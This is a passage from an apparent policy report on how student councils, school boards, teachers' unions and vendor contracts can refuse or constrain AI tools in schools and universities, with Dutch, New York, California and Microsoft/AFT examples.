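Students and staff at Radboud University in Nijmegen had more success against the same program. Radboud's executive board also denied that it needed consent, according to Vox's *Participational bodies block the use of online proctoring* (2021). The University Joint Assembly, which combines the works council and the student council, took the dispute to the foundation board above the executive. The foundation board appointed a committee under former minister Wim Deetman to make a binding ruling. In December 2020 the committee decided that the assembly did have a right of consent, because privacy matters so much to students.

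The assembly used it in March 2021 to refuse Proctorio for the next academic year. Its members thought the invasion of privacy was disproportionate and said the executive board had not shown that there were no alternatives. The student council's president pointed out that the university still had six months to develop other kinds of exam. The board now lacked the consent it needed, though it could still try to persuade the assembly or start another dispute.

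The Dutch education minister, Ingrid van Engelshoven, held that councils had no statutory right of consent over ways of preventing fraud. In *Vragen van het lid Westerveld* (Westerveld and Van Engelshoven, 2021), a member of parliament asked how she reconciled this with the Radboud ruling. The minister replied that Radboud had applied its own regulations, within the law. She did not want a statutory right, because students would then help decide how a university could detect their own cheating.

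Her objection has some force, since people who are being checked for cheating shouldn't control the checks. But a council can agree that a university must catch cheats and still object to filming bedrooms, and at Radboud the staff's representatives refused as well. The minister also had trouble separating exam policy from surveillance. She had earlier told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the programme committees' right to advise on the form of exams did not cover proctoring, because it was a kind of fraud prevention. In June she accepted that the right did cover holding exams online. The practical lesson for student councils from the two universities is to get the institution's own participation rules to cover software that monitors or assesses students before anyone proposes buying it.

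### Boards that vote on purchases

In American school districts, the school board usually has the power to refuse a purchase. In New York City, that board is the Panel for Educational Policy. A 2022 state law let the mayor appoint 13 of the panel's 23 voting members and each of the five borough presidents appoint one, while the leaders of the city's parent councils elect the other five. The law also barred the mayor and borough presidents from removing members because of how they voted, so the panel can reject a proposal even though the mayor appoints most of its members. Teachers and students have no voting seats of their own.

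The panel votes on the education department's major contracts. Unlike a Dutch council, it doesn't have to show that a purchase touches a listed subject, and no disputes committee can overrule its refusal. The department can, however, bring a refused contract back for another vote.

In 2024 the department proposed to spend $1.9 million on Amira, an AI reading tutor. *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the department withdrew the proposal after the comptroller, the elected official who oversees the city's finances, intervened over unresolved concerns about student privacy and governance. By then more than 46,000 students in 162 public schools had reportedly used the tutor. An official with no vote on the panel was therefore at least partly responsible for the withdrawal. A public vote still helps such an official, because it puts the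 price and the vendor's name on an agenda before the money is committed.

But many AI tools can reach classrooms without a large contract. Fuligni and colleagues list other New York examples, including a teaching assistant that the city piloted with Microsoft and another, YourWai, that teachers in northern Brooklyn were trained to use. They describe a pattern in which tools enter schools through pilots, partnerships and purchases, while students and families raise concerns informally and often afterwards. A panel that votes only on contracts may first see a tool when thousands of children are already using it. Setting general conditions for AI, or halting it altogether as the city's moratorium campaigners demanded, requires a policy as well as votes on individual contracts.

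### Refusing a system that is already in place

A board's refusal may not last if the department can resubmit the rejected contract. Suppose a board votes in August against renewing software its schools rely on. Officials could return in October, warn that switching it off would disrupt the schools, and win the second vote.

The officials might well be right about the disruption, and that makes it hard to veto a system an institution has come to rely on. When a district first considers the essay scorer, refusing it changes very little, because teachers go on marking as before. Three years later, the district may have larger classes, a shorter marking period and years of scores stored in the vendor's format. Board members who dislike the tool then have to choose, as the vendor knows, between keeping it and leaving a teacher with 140 essays to mark in the middle of term.

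A veto is more effective if people can use it early. At Radboud, the assembly refused about half a year before the exams, which left time to design different ones. The Amsterdam students went to court when exams were already under way and the buildings were closed, and the judges accepted that the university had no alternative for some courses.

Dutch school law partly addresses this problem. For certain decisions, including joining an educational project or a lasting partnership with another institution, the board may not go ahead until it has settled the consequences for staff, parents and pupils. The groups concerned have consent rights over those consequences. Arends explains that this prevents a board from presenting people with a decision it can no longer reverse if the effects turn out badly. An AI pilot might count as an educational project, although the board could dispute that.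 A school board elsewhere could adopt a similar rule itself. It could refuse to vote on any AI contract unless the administration explains how the school would manage without the tool, and it could schedule renewals for the spring, which would leave the summer to replace it. The contract would also have to let the district leave and take its data.

Schools can also give up some tools more easily than others. Amira, a reading tutor, had already reached 162 schools when the department withdrew the proposal. It supplements what a teacher does, so schools can go back to books. Giving up software that runs payroll or the timetable is harder. Affected people should therefore probably worry most about the dull systems that everything else depends on, even though people seldom come to board meetings in large numbers to discuss them.

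### Councils that advise

Most of the new bodies schools have set up for AI can only advise. The ones described here produced thoughtful proposals that nobody was required to adopt.

The Brookings commentary *Enhancing student agency through school AI councils* (2026) recommends a student AI council in every school. At Study Hall School in Lucknow, India, a student task force has researched AI and written guidelines for its use, and is helping to shape school policy. In Austin, Texas, students led by a high school junior, Ruhan Gupta, have proposed a twelve-member council to their district. Its members would test and audit AI tools, contribute to policy and talk to other students and families.

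Brookings would also have such councils advise teachers on assignments and contribute to purchasing decisions. One student argued that students should be able to review contracts because the data is theirs. This would help even without a vote, since students who had read the essay scorer's contract could tell the school board what data it lets the vendor keep. But reviewing the contract wouldn't give them the power to reject it. Brookings warns that councils risk becoming tokenistic without defined roles and real influence. It also cites research showing that students at schools in richer areas more often take part in substantive decisions, while those in poorer areas tend to organise dances.

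Adults can be in the same position. The AI policy of Unicoz (2025), a Dutch school group, provides for an advisory body with members from across the organisation and possibly outside experts. This body may well understand the technology better than a participation council does, but it lacks the council's statutory rights. A board that has consulted it must still get the council's consent where the Act requires it.

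Cajon Valley, the Californian district whose students, teachers and school leaders wrote an AI policy together, prepared them unusually well. It spent more than a year educating staff about AI before drafting began. It invited every employee, including custodians and office managers, to a nearby AI event, and several hundred took an interest. The superintendent, David Miyashiro, told Klein that a policy imposed from above would not work. He named the school board, the labour unions and the principals as the district's decision-makers. The draft was due before the school board in December 2025, and the board could change or reject it. The unions could press their members' concerns through bargaining, but students had no comparable power once they had handed over the draft.

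The best documented example is much smaller. In *Participatory, not Punitive*, Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026) worked with students who had just taken a graduate design course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Of the 21 students in the course, ten completed a screening form, and eight were paid $20 an hour to join three workshops in March and April 2025. Two more gave only interviews, because they had dissenting views on AI or couldn't make the dates. Two student researchers led the workshops without faculty present. Kotturi, who had taught the course, saw only transcripts from which the student researchers had removed names.

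In the first workshop, the participants compared how they actually used AI, and some admitted to breaking course rules. One had relied on ChatGPT for 80 to 90% of the work on assignments. Each participant then chose five topics, mostly from a list of 24 that the student leaders had prepared, and drafted a rule for each. The research team reduced the 40 drafts to ten. In the second workshop, the students began turning the rules into a *zine*, a small homemade booklet. In the third, they tried out the rules by redesigning the screens of AI tools.

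Several of the ten rules were stricter or more specific than one might expect from students writing their own:

- AI may do at most half the work on an assignment.
- Instructors should give examples of acceptable and unacceptable use for every assignment.
- Students should explain their use of AI in two or three sentences instead of handing in chat logs.
- Instructors who expect students to disclose their use of AI should disclose their own, including in grading.
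- Everyone in a class should have access to the same tools.

A faculty committee might not have written the rule on instructors' own use of AI. Seki and colleagues also found that taking part led students to use AI more deliberately, but this rests on self-reports from a handful of paid volunteers, and the researchers don't claim that their findings apply to students in general.

Even here the students didn't have the final say over the text. One proposed using AI only in the later stages of a design, so that the ideas would be the student's own. The research team checked the drafts against published studies, some of which suggested that AI could help with early ideas, and the final rule allows AI for brainstorming. The team did check with participants that it had kept their meaning.

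The research team distributed more than 300 copies of the zine on campus, and the university's library archived it, but no committee had agreed beforehand to adopt the rules or explain why not. Kotturi chose to apply them the next time the course ran, but that choice covered only one course, and the next lecturer to teach it can choose differently.

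## Collective bargaining by teachers and staff

Unlike the rules that students wrote in Baltimore County, a union contract binds the employer until it expires. If the employer breaks it, the union can usually take the dispute to an outside arbitrator. Education unions have only begun to put AI terms in their contracts. The National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining in Higher Education's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding in Collective Bargaining Agreements Related to AI* (2026) lists such terms at five four-year institutions and one community college. The National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union, did not vote to develop model language until July 2025, as Education Week (2025) reported.

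### From a demand to a binding rule

Suppose the district with the essay scorer is in Massachusetts and wants every English teacher to use the tool from September. The teachers' union can turn its objection into a binding rule in five steps:

1. The union sends a *demand to bargain*, a letter that identifies the change and asks the district to negotiate before making it.
2. The two sides negotiate. State law requires good faith, but it doesn't compel either side to accept a proposal or make a concession.
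3. If they agree, they put the terms in the contract or in a side agreement, often called a memorandum of understanding.
4. If the district later breaks a term, the teacher or her union files a *grievance*, a written complaint that goes up through the district's managers.
5. If the managers reject the grievance, the union can go to *arbitration*. An arbitrator whom both sides have accepted hears the evidence and gives a ruling, which a court will overturn only on narrow grounds.

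If the district starts using the scorer without negotiating, the union can file an *unfair-practice charge* with the state labour board. The board can order the district to undo the change and bargain. It can't write the contract, so a district that bargains in good faith can still refuse the union's proposals. The union's options then depend on the state. Teachers in California and Pennsylvania may strike under certain conditions, while Massachusetts and New York forbid teacher strikes.

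The Massachusetts Teachers Association's toolkit has a sample demand to bargain, with draft contract terms for schoolteachers, support staff, university faculty and other university employees. It also reproduces a planning sheet from the Somerville Educators' Union. Under that plan, members would first vote to endorse the campaign. The union would then send the school committee a request for information, a demand to bargain and a call for a moratorium. The moratorium would immediately pause the use of generative AI and "agentic" AI, which takes actions by itself, until the two sides agree on contract language and student policies.

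In some parts of the United States, teachers and staff cannot bargain collectively. Federal law governs bargaining at most private universities, but staff at public schools and universities bargain under state law. North Carolina voids union contracts with public employers, and Texas bars school districts from bargaining with teachers. A Texas teachers' association can still lobby the school board, but the board has no duty to negotiate.

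### What the employer must negotiate

The duty to bargain covers *mandatory subjects*, mainly pay, hours and working conditions. Employers may decide other matters alone, including most questions of educational policy, or choose to negotiate them. Even when they decide alone, they often have to bargain over the effects on staff.

An AI tool can fall on either side of this line, depending on what the employer does with it. For the essay scorer, a labour board might plausibly divide the possibilities like this:

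| What the district does | Must it negotiate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the scorer to teachers as an optional aid | Probably not | Choosing teaching materials is usually educational policy |
| Lets its marks count toward students' grades | Probably not the decision itself | Grading policy, though it may affect teachers' work |
| Makes teachers check every mark and answer appeals | Probably, at least over the effects | It changes their workload |
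| Uses its logs to rate teachers | Probably | It changes how the employer evaluates staff |
| Gives it marking that union members did for pay | Often | It moves work away from the people the union represents |

State laws differ on which subjects require bargaining. The Massachusetts statute names class size and workload as subjects for teachers' bargaining, which helps a union argue that a marking tool is also subject to bargaining. Somerville's union goes further, taking the bargaining position that AI itself is a mandatory subject. A labour board could well reject that position for a tool that doesn't change anyone's job.

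Pennsylvania's statute lists "utilization of technology" among the matters of managerial policy that a public employer need not bargain over. The employer only has to "meet and discuss" such policies where they affect working conditions, which gives unions a right to be consulted. Franklin (2026), in *Professor Claude?*, reported in September that faculty, graduate students and staff at the University of Pittsburgh were seeking protection in their contracts against AI teachers and evaluators, as were unions at Pennsylvania's state universities. The wording of these proposals matters because a clause about who evaluates a lecturer looks like a working condition, while one about which software the university may license would fall under the technology exemption.

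### Two charges against California State University

A union at Sacramento State, a campus of California State University, got results within minutes because the campus accepted that it had to bargain. In October 2024 the campus's chief AI officer, Alexander Sidorkin, gave an academic senate committee a presentation on chatbots for students in a mental health crisis. The California Faculty Association represents the university's counsellors as well as its teaching staff. At 2:40 the next afternoon, one of its representatives emailed the campus's labour relations director and threatened to file a charge. The director replied at 2:56 that he had spoken to Sidorkin, and that the university and its unions had to bargain before anyone used or shared any bot that did union members' work.

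In January 2025 Sidorkin offered lecturers a tutoring bot built from their own course materials. The union objected again, and he withdrew the offer a day later on instructions from campus leaders.

The California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice Charge* (2025), filed with the state labour board, alleged that a California State University campus had put a counselling bot online and released another bot that gave staff wrong answers about their contract. The union asked the board to halt any bots doing members' work and restore the previous arrangements. California State University (2025) replied that the campus had never put a counselling bot into use and that the union had never demanded to negotiate. In its email, the union had told the campus not to replace counsellors with the bot but had not asked for a meeting. A union can avoid that argument by demanding bargaining and proposing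 dates in its first objection.

The case settled in March 2026. CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* quotes the campus's promise not to introduce bots "with the primary purpose of performing bargaining unit work or evaluating faculty" without bargaining first. The California Faculty Association's *Protecting our Jobs from AI!* describes a broader deal that includes notice whenever AI affects members' work and a list of every use of AI on campus by the end of May. The "primary purpose" wording might not cover a general chatbot, which has no single purpose, or a gradebook program that also drafts comments on essays.

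The same union's other charge concerns an AI initiative that the university launched in February 2025. The initiative gave all students and faculty access to ChatGPT under a $17 million contract with its developer, OpenAI. The union argues that the university should have negotiated over the effects on faculty, including on the intellectual property they keep on the university's learning platforms. According to the California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice Charge on A.I. Initiative Filed Against CSU Admin*, the university's labour officials did not think the initiative affected terms of employment.

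The board's hearing began only in June 2026 and was due to continue on 23 July, according to the California Faculty Association's *CFA's PERB Hearing on Management's AI Initiative Now Underway*. After the hearing, an administrative law judge writes a proposed decision, which either side may appeal. There appears to be no ruling yet. The university has since renewed the ChatGPT contract for three years at $13 million a year. Even if the union wins, it will probably be negotiating over the effects of a system that hundreds of thousands of people already use.

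### What a clause lets a member enforce

Once a term is in the contract, the question is what it requires the employer to do, and the union no longer has to argue about whether the issue was a mandatory subject of bargaining. The AFT's toolkit, updated in May 2026, collects clauses that its local unions have won, ranging from a ban on certain layoffs to a promise to hold a meeting.

| Employer and staff | Term | What a member can enforce | What the employer can still do |
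|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Illinois University, faculty and academic staff (2026) | No layoffs as a "direct result" of generative AI | Getting the job back | Leave vacancies empty, or lay people off for another reason |
| City University of New York (CUNY), faculty (2023–27) | Every course has a teacher of record who holds an instructional staff title | A human appointment for each course | Enlarge the class and let software help with marking |
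| University of Michigan, librarians, archivists and curators (2025–29) | No AI copy of an employee's voice or likeness without written consent | A veto over being imitated | Use AI for other work |
| Heartland Community College, faculty (2025) | A committee reviews proposed AI policies and tools | Disclosure of documents and a chance to make recommendations | Reject the recommendations |
| Brown University, postdoctoral researchers (2025–29) | Notice and discussion of AI policies that affect working conditions | Being told, and a discussion | Adopt the policy anyway |

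CUNY's clause doesn't mention AI, which may be an advantage. To enforce it, a union would only have to prove that nobody with the right job title is teaching a course, not what kind of software the course uses. But the clause protects only the teacher's appointment, not the work of teaching, so a lecturer could be the teacher of record for 300 students and never read their essays.

Most of the AI terms that the National Center found rely on joint committees. At Miami University in Ohio, staff can take violations of the AI memorandum to arbitration, but the memorandum mainly obliges the parties to discuss their concerns, so an arbitrator could order little more than a meeting. Committees are useful for a technology that neither side understands well yet, particularly if they bring in outside experts. However, a union that agrees to handle new technology through a committee may waive its right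 to bargain when the technology arrives. Oregon State University's letter of agreement avoids this by preserving the union's bargaining rights alongside the committee.

Some unions have asked for a consent right. The Seattle Education Association's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal* (2026) would require the district to get the union's written agreement before using AI to replace or reduce members' work. The Professional Staff Union's *Workload Proposal 5* (2024) would ban management at the University of Massachusetts from using generative AI for work that a member would otherwise do, while leaving members free to use it themselves. Both are opening positions, which employers seldom accept in full.

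The AFT, which has separately made agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic, also publishes model contract language on shared control of AI policy, job security, workload and a right to audit generative AI systems. The audit right could help students most. If teachers suspect that the essay scorer marks down English learners, an audit could compare its marks with human marks on the same essays. The district would have to secure the auditors' access in its contract with the vendor.

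### From a broken promise to a remedy

Suppose a university in Illinois has the same clause as Eastern Illinois and breaches it. The university buys software that comments on students' drafts, and three months later it lays off two of the writing instructors who used to comment on drafts. The union files a grievance and requests the budget papers, the vendor's sales pitch and the emails about the purchase.

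The university answers that it laid them off because money was short. This will often be at least partly true. In October 2025, before the memorandum, the real Eastern Illinois announced cuts that it attributed to falling revenue, including the loss of more than $1 million in federal funding. The Daily Eastern News' *Eastern eliminates 44 staff positions* (2025) reports that the university eliminated 17 staff positions and chose not to bring back 23 instructors on annual contracts and four academic support professionals. It also left 19 other positions unfilled. Nothing suggests that AI had a part in these cuts. But a university that did replace people with software could cut their jobs in the same way, and might argue that letting an annual contract lapse isn't a layoff.

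In the invented case, the arbitrator has to decide whether the layoffs were a "direct result" of using the software. The union would probably win if a memo justified the licence fee by the two salaries the software would save. Its case would be much weaker if the university made the cuts first and bought the software a year later to cope with having fewer staff.

If the union wins, the usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay. The same union, University Professionals of Illinois, won this remedy at Western Illinois University in a dispute that did not concern AI. The university had laid off all nine of its librarians and two other professionals, and the Illinois Federation of Teachers reports that the arbitrator found the layoffs illegal. The AFT says five of the librarians and the two other professionals will be offered their jobs back with back pay. The ruling came on 31 May 2026, about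 a year after the layoffs, and some of the laid-off staff may have found other work by then.

If the university ignored the award, the union could go to the state's educational labour board, because Illinois treats refusal to obey a binding award as an unfair practice. The members therefore have an enforceable remedy, but the instructors return to a university that still uses the software to comment on drafts. A better clause would cover lapsed contracts and unfilled posts. It would also require the university to prove that any cuts within, say, two years of introducing a tool that does the same work had another cause.

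### Where employers resist

Employers may readily promise limits on AI when the promises aren't binding. In contract talks in March 2026, California State University's opening offer, *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), accepted that only a human could be the teacher of record. But its preamble described the whole document as "aspirational" and not meant to create new rights or obligations. A lecturer who filed a grievance under the memorandum might therefore have nothing to enforce.

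The union replied by proposing a binding contract article. The California Faculty Association's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would ban California State University from using AI to evaluate or monitor faculty, and from giving AI other work that union members do. In July the university rejected those bans and kept its preamble, but offered a commitment that AI would not "independently determine employment actions".

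The difference matters in practice. Suppose a dean reads an AI summary of student comments and then refuses a lecturer's promotion. Under the union's wording, the lecturer wins by showing that the dean used the summary. Under the university's, she would have to show that the dean made no real decision of his own, which is very hard to prove. (Teachers have also challenged software ratings in court, with different arguments.)

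In August the legislature enacted a law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026), that requires the teacher of record at the university to be a person. The two sides already agreed on this point, but the rest of their dispute remains open. In November, 97% of the union members who voted authorised a strike over pay and workloads as well as AI. Farzan (2026) reports in *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1* that it will start on 1 February 2027 if there is no new contract.

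Harvard University's draft *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) left the use of AI to the university's "sole discretion" and let the union raise concerns in a committee. A union might do better with no AI clause than with this one, because signing it could make it harder to argue later that the university must bargain over a particular tool.

An Ontario ruling suggests that older contract clauses may already give workers some protection when employers introduce AI. Under provincial law, when hospitals and unions can't agree on a new contract, an arbitration board sets its terms, a process called *interest arbitration*. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union wanted hospitals to give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. On 17 August 2026 the board refused, in a decision covering 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions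 push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that the board saw no need to change the contract's article on technological change because its wording was already broad enough to cover AI.

The union did not win notice of every use of AI, but it gained a useful statement about the article already in its contract. School unions could check their own contracts for similar articles, some of which date from the arrival of office computers. However, an old clause may apply only when technology displaces staff, in which case it would not cover an AI scoring tool that changes teachers' daily work without displacing any of them.

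### The Hollywood writers' terms

The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, won its first AI terms in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios can still use AI, but they can't treat its output as a writer's work or as source material. This prevents them from using an AI-written draft to reduce the fee or credit of the writer who rewrites it. Studios must also tell writers if material they give them was generated by AI, and they can't require writers to use AI.

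Unlike a ban on layoffs, this approach removes part of the reason for replacing people, so nobody has to prove why a studio made a decision. A school contract could do the same by counting every essay toward a teacher's workload, whether or not software has marked it first. The district could then buy the software to give students faster feedback, but not to justify larger classes.

The guild did not resolve the large question of whether studios need permission to train AI on writers' scripts, and only reserved the right to object. The contract also expired on 1 May 2026, so the guild had less than three years before the AI terms came up for negotiation again. Teachers' contracts have the same weakness, although a short term can help when the technology changes faster than expected.

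### Jobs, learning and students

A union's legal duty is to the employees it represents, and students have no vote on what it demands. Critics conclude that unions will put jobs before learning. What happened to the tutoring bot at Sacramento State is fairly good evidence for this view. Sidorkin told CalMatters that about 18 professors sent him course material on the first day. The union's objection ended the project the next day, and there is no sign that anyone asked the students. The university pointed out that the union didn't represent the campus's tutors. Sidorkin, now a professor there and a member of the union, said he was disappointed in it.

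The unions reply that teachers' working conditions are students' learning conditions. Patrick Oberle, a geographer at Sacramento State and a union member, worries that a campus could encourage professors to hand their marking to AI and then put more students in each class. He acknowledges that this hasn't formally happened. If it did, professors would have worse jobs and students would get less of their attention, so a limit on class size would help both. Somerville's union says its last contract showed that it could bargain over student learning conditions even where the employer had no duty to discuss them.

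The reply is convincing for marking and counselling, where students usually want a person's time and the union wants to protect it. It is less convincing for tools that do something nobody was doing before, such as a bot that answers coursework questions at midnight, because they take little work away from lecturers. The university's survey also suggests that students and staff have different complaints. Just over half of faculty said AI had affected their teaching negatively, while only a third of students said their professors taught them to use it effectively. Some of those students may want more AI in their courses.

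Unions can consult students before writing their demands. The faculty union at Rutgers University surveyed its members before proposing a contract article on technology in April 2026 (Paris, 2026, *Meeting the Moment*), and a union could ask students similar questions. Oregon law lets student governments at public universities send representatives to faculty bargaining, where they can comment but not vote. But the parties to the contract are the union and the employer, so if they agree to drop a clause that students helped write, the students can't file a grievance.

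## Contracts that bind AI companies

A union contract binds the school district but not its software vendor, which didn't sign it. Similarly, a Dutch council's veto or an American school board's vote can keep the essay scorer out of the classroom but can't make the vendor delete a student's essays. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act places its duties on schools, which are supposed to control what their contractors do with student records. Some state laws and a federal law on children under 13 bind companies directly, but they mostly leave enforcement to regulators. The purchase contract is often the only tool a school itself can use against a developer.

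The district's contract may bind only the vendor that sells the essay scorer. If the district wants the AI company behind the scorer to keep student essays out of its training data, the contract needs a *flow-down clause*, which requires the vendor to get that promise from the AI company. If the AI company breaks the promise, the district normally has to claim against the vendor.

### The clauses that matter

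The district's power over the scorer depends largely on seven clauses. Each has a weak version that looks much the same at first glance.

| Clause | What the district needs | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | A list of what the vendor may do with essays and marks, and a ban on everything else | Permission to use data "to improve our services" |
| Audit | Access to test the scorer and to check how the vendor handles data | A certificate of data security |
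| Notice of new features | Written warning before a new feature or model goes live | A notice somewhere on the vendor's website |
| Off switch | Power to disable one feature, or the tool for one age group | A switch for the whole product only |
| Deletion | A fixed deadline and written confirmation | Deletion "within a reasonable time" |
| Termination | A way out in mid-contract, with the data and a refund | An exit only after the vendor has had unlimited time to fix the problem |
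| Damages | Enough money to cover the harm | A cap at the fees the district has paid |

A weak audit clause in a contract is easy to miss. It may require only a security audit, which checks things like who can open a file but not whether an AI scorer marks down English learners.

A small district has little hope of negotiating all seven with a large technology company, so it usually accepts the company's standard terms. In 2026 the AFT instead negotiated one set of terms nationally, which any district could add to its own contract.

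### The Microsoft agreement

Microsoft was the first company to sign, on 7 September 2026. The other party is the National Academy for AI Instruction, a centre in New York City that trains teachers to use AI. According to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026), the AFT created the Academy in July 2025 with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a five-year, $23 million partnership. AFT president Randi Weingarten signed for the Academy, and Microsoft president Brad Smith for the company.

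The agreement, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), consists of ten principles, general terms and four addenda. The principles protect a district only if it opts in. Microsoft had 90 days from signing to make the terms available on request, through a process that is easy to find and use. A district can add the terms to an existing contract, and may word them differently if the new wording protects students at least as well. In its fact sheet, also titled *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, Microsoft gives 1 November 2026 as the starting date and promises that districts won't have to renegotiate or renew their contracts.

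*Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports Smith as saying that the protections would take effect in every district on 1 November, even if the district did nothing. Neither the signed text nor the fact sheet supports this. A district that relied on his remark could discover during a dispute that its contract had never changed, so it should send the request.

### What Microsoft may do with student data

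The training ban covers students' prompts, the answers they get, their files and their grades, along with data from teachers and administrators. Microsoft may not use any of this to train or improve an AI model, even after removing names. The ban also covers data Microsoft collected before it signed, and it continues after the agreement ends.

The one exception is for safety and security. Microsoft may process student data to detect or prevent harms such as self-harm, grooming, threats of violence or attacks on the system, and may use it to improve a filter built for that purpose. If a student tells a study assistant that she wants to hurt herself, Microsoft could use her message to improve the filter that catches such messages, but not to improve how the assistant explains algebra. Microsoft must use as little data as it reasonably can and prove that each use meets the conditions. If the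 Academy asks, a senior officer must also confirm in writing every year that nothing learned from student data has passed from the safety systems into other products.

The ban does not cover *telemetry*, which is technical data about how the product runs, once Microsoft has removed anything that could reasonably identify a student or teacher. Microsoft may use telemetry to improve its products, but not to train generative models, target advertising or build user profiles.

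Microsoft also needs a district's written approval before it logs keystrokes, collects biometric data such as voice prints, or infers emotions. An addendum exempts Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, two tools that help students practise public speaking.

The deletion clause gives Microsoft 180 days to remove data from its active systems once a district starts a deletion. Backup copies also have a 180-day limit, and it is unclear whether the two periods run at the same time. A district that orders a deletion on 1 September could therefore still be waiting at the end of February, or possibly until the following August. Microsoft may keep some data longer where the law or a safety investigation requires it. It must confirm in writing that it has finished only if the district asks.

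### Human review and forbidden uses

The fourth principle bars AI systems from making decisions for teachers and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". Because the principle only requires "allowing" for review, the essay scorer would probably pass as long as the teacher can overrule a mark, even if she hardly ever does.

The same principle contains a list of forbidden uses, which allows "no exceptions":

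- automated grading without human review
- automated disciplinary decisions or recommendations
- automated placement in courses, ability groups or special education
- emotional or psychological assessment of students or educators
- surveillance to predict how they will behave

The list binds only the Academy, which promises to teach educators that they cannot use AI in these ways. Neither Microsoft nor the district promises to prevent such uses, and another clause says that districts take on no new obligations and need not change their existing practices. A district with the Standard in its contract could therefore let software grade essays that no teacher looks at without breaking the agreement, though a parent who read the list could easily conclude otherwise.

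The eighth principle comes closest to addressing the scorer's problem with English learners. Microsoft must test its tools on diverse groups of students, and it must not release one that works materially worse for English learners, students of colour or students with disabilities unless it discloses the known limitations and presents a plan to fix them. Microsoft can therefore still release a biased tool, but a district can ask for the disclosure and the plan. Within a year Microsoft must also pay for an independent, peer-reviewed study of how its school products perform for different groups. The Academy or an academic institution picks the researchers, and Microsoft has no say over their findings.

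### New features, data breaches and leaving

Microsoft must notify a district before it activates a feature that collects new data, acts by itself or materially changes how the AI operates. It must also let administrators manage the settings. Features that take actions outside Microsoft's systems, such as buying something, stay off for students until an administrator turns them on. Districts can also switch whole products on or off by age, grade and use.

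This would help with an unannounced model update in October if the update counted as a material change. But the agreement sets no notice period, and the notice can be a post on a website. (The Academy's own checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", which don't appear in the principle itself.) A new version of the model is also harder to switch off than a new feature, because the company may have stopped running the old version.

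Microsoft must tell the district about any confirmed or reasonably suspected unauthorised access to student data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, even if its investigation is unfinished.

The principles run for two years, until September 2028, and continue only if both sides renew them in writing. Microsoft can leave earlier on 60 days' notice. If a district has already added the terms to its own contract, they should last as long as that contract does. The Standard confirms this for a company that the Academy expels but doesn't address a company that leaves by choice. Districts have a good reason to add the terms now, because Microsoft might later stop offering them.

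### Which products the agreement covers

The Standard applies only to generative AI products that a company has designed and marketed mainly for education, and that people use by signing in under a school's agreement. It excludes general-purpose software, including office, search and cloud products, even when a school licenses it.

This excludes a lot of what teachers use. The Standard doesn't apply when a teacher pastes essays into a general workplace assistant. It doesn't cover the essay scorer in the example either, because that vendor hasn't signed. Renting the model through Microsoft's cloud wouldn't change this, since the cloud service is a general-purpose product. The district would have to negotiate with the vendor, perhaps using the Standard as a draft.

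### Who can enforce the agreement

As a rule, only the parties to a contract can sue over it. Courts make an exception for outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit. But when a public body signs a contract, American courts usually presume that it didn't intend to let members of the public sue.

Once a district has added the terms, it can enforce them as part of its own contract. It can seek damages, ask a court for an urgent order, and end the contract if Microsoft doesn't fix a serious breach. These are the remedies "available under its agreement", so any limit the contract already sets on damages probably still applies.

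The Academy must go through a longer procedure:

1. It raises the alleged breach, and the two sides discuss in good faith how to correct it.
2. Microsoft gets a "reasonable" period to fix it, with no fixed maximum. While Microsoft is working diligently on a fix, the Academy can't expel it just for being unfinished.
3. If they disagree about the breach, the deadline or the fix, senior representatives of both sides have to consult.
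4. If that fails, the Academy or the AFT can expel Microsoft from the Standard and pursue other legal remedies. They can announce the expulsion, but normally have to give Microsoft five business days to comment on the text first.

The Academy, the AFT or a district can still go straight to court for an injunction where one is reasonably necessary to stop serious continuing harm or prohibited training.

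Teachers, students and parents are not parties to the contract. Microsoft must publish plain-language guides for families, but no third party may rely on that section or enforce it. If Microsoft doesn't publish the guides, only the Academy can act, and only through its notice-and-cure procedure. The same restriction applies to the fairness study. A parent would also have difficulty enforcing the other sections, since the remedies clauses mention only the Academy, the AFT and districts. The parent's lawyer might argue that third parties can enforce those sections because the contract expressly excludes them from only two.

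### When a student's prompts end up in training

Suppose a company has signed the Standard and a district has added the terms to its contract for the company's study assistant. A ninth-grader gives the company's newest model the first lines of a short story that she has typed only into the assistant. The model reproduces the next two paragraphs almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the company trained the model on her prompts.

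Her prompts are student data, and training a general model to write stories is not a safety use, so the company has probably broken the first principle. She can't enforce it herself, but several others can or must act.

| Who | What they can or must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The student or her parents | Report it to the district, and ask to see and erase what the assistant has stored about her (Principles 3 and 7) | No deadline for the company's answer |
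| The district | Demand the company's records of its safety uses (Principle 1) | No fixed deadline |
| The district | Give notice of a breach, then end the contract or seek damages (Principle 5) | After the cure period in its own contract |
| The district, the Academy or the AFT | Ask a court to stop the training (Principle 5) | At once |
| The Academy | Start the procedure that can lead to expulsion (Principle 5) | After a "reasonable" time to cure |
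| The company | Notify the district, if this counts as a data breach (Principle 5) | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| The company | Delete her stored prompts once the district starts the deletion (Principle 3) | 180 days |

The 72-hour deadline may not apply. The Standard defines a breach as unauthorised access to data, or its unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction. The company could argue that its engineers already had access and merely used the data for the wrong purpose. The district would reply that nobody had authorised access for training. The definition could support either reading, so a district would benefit from adding "unauthorised use" to it.

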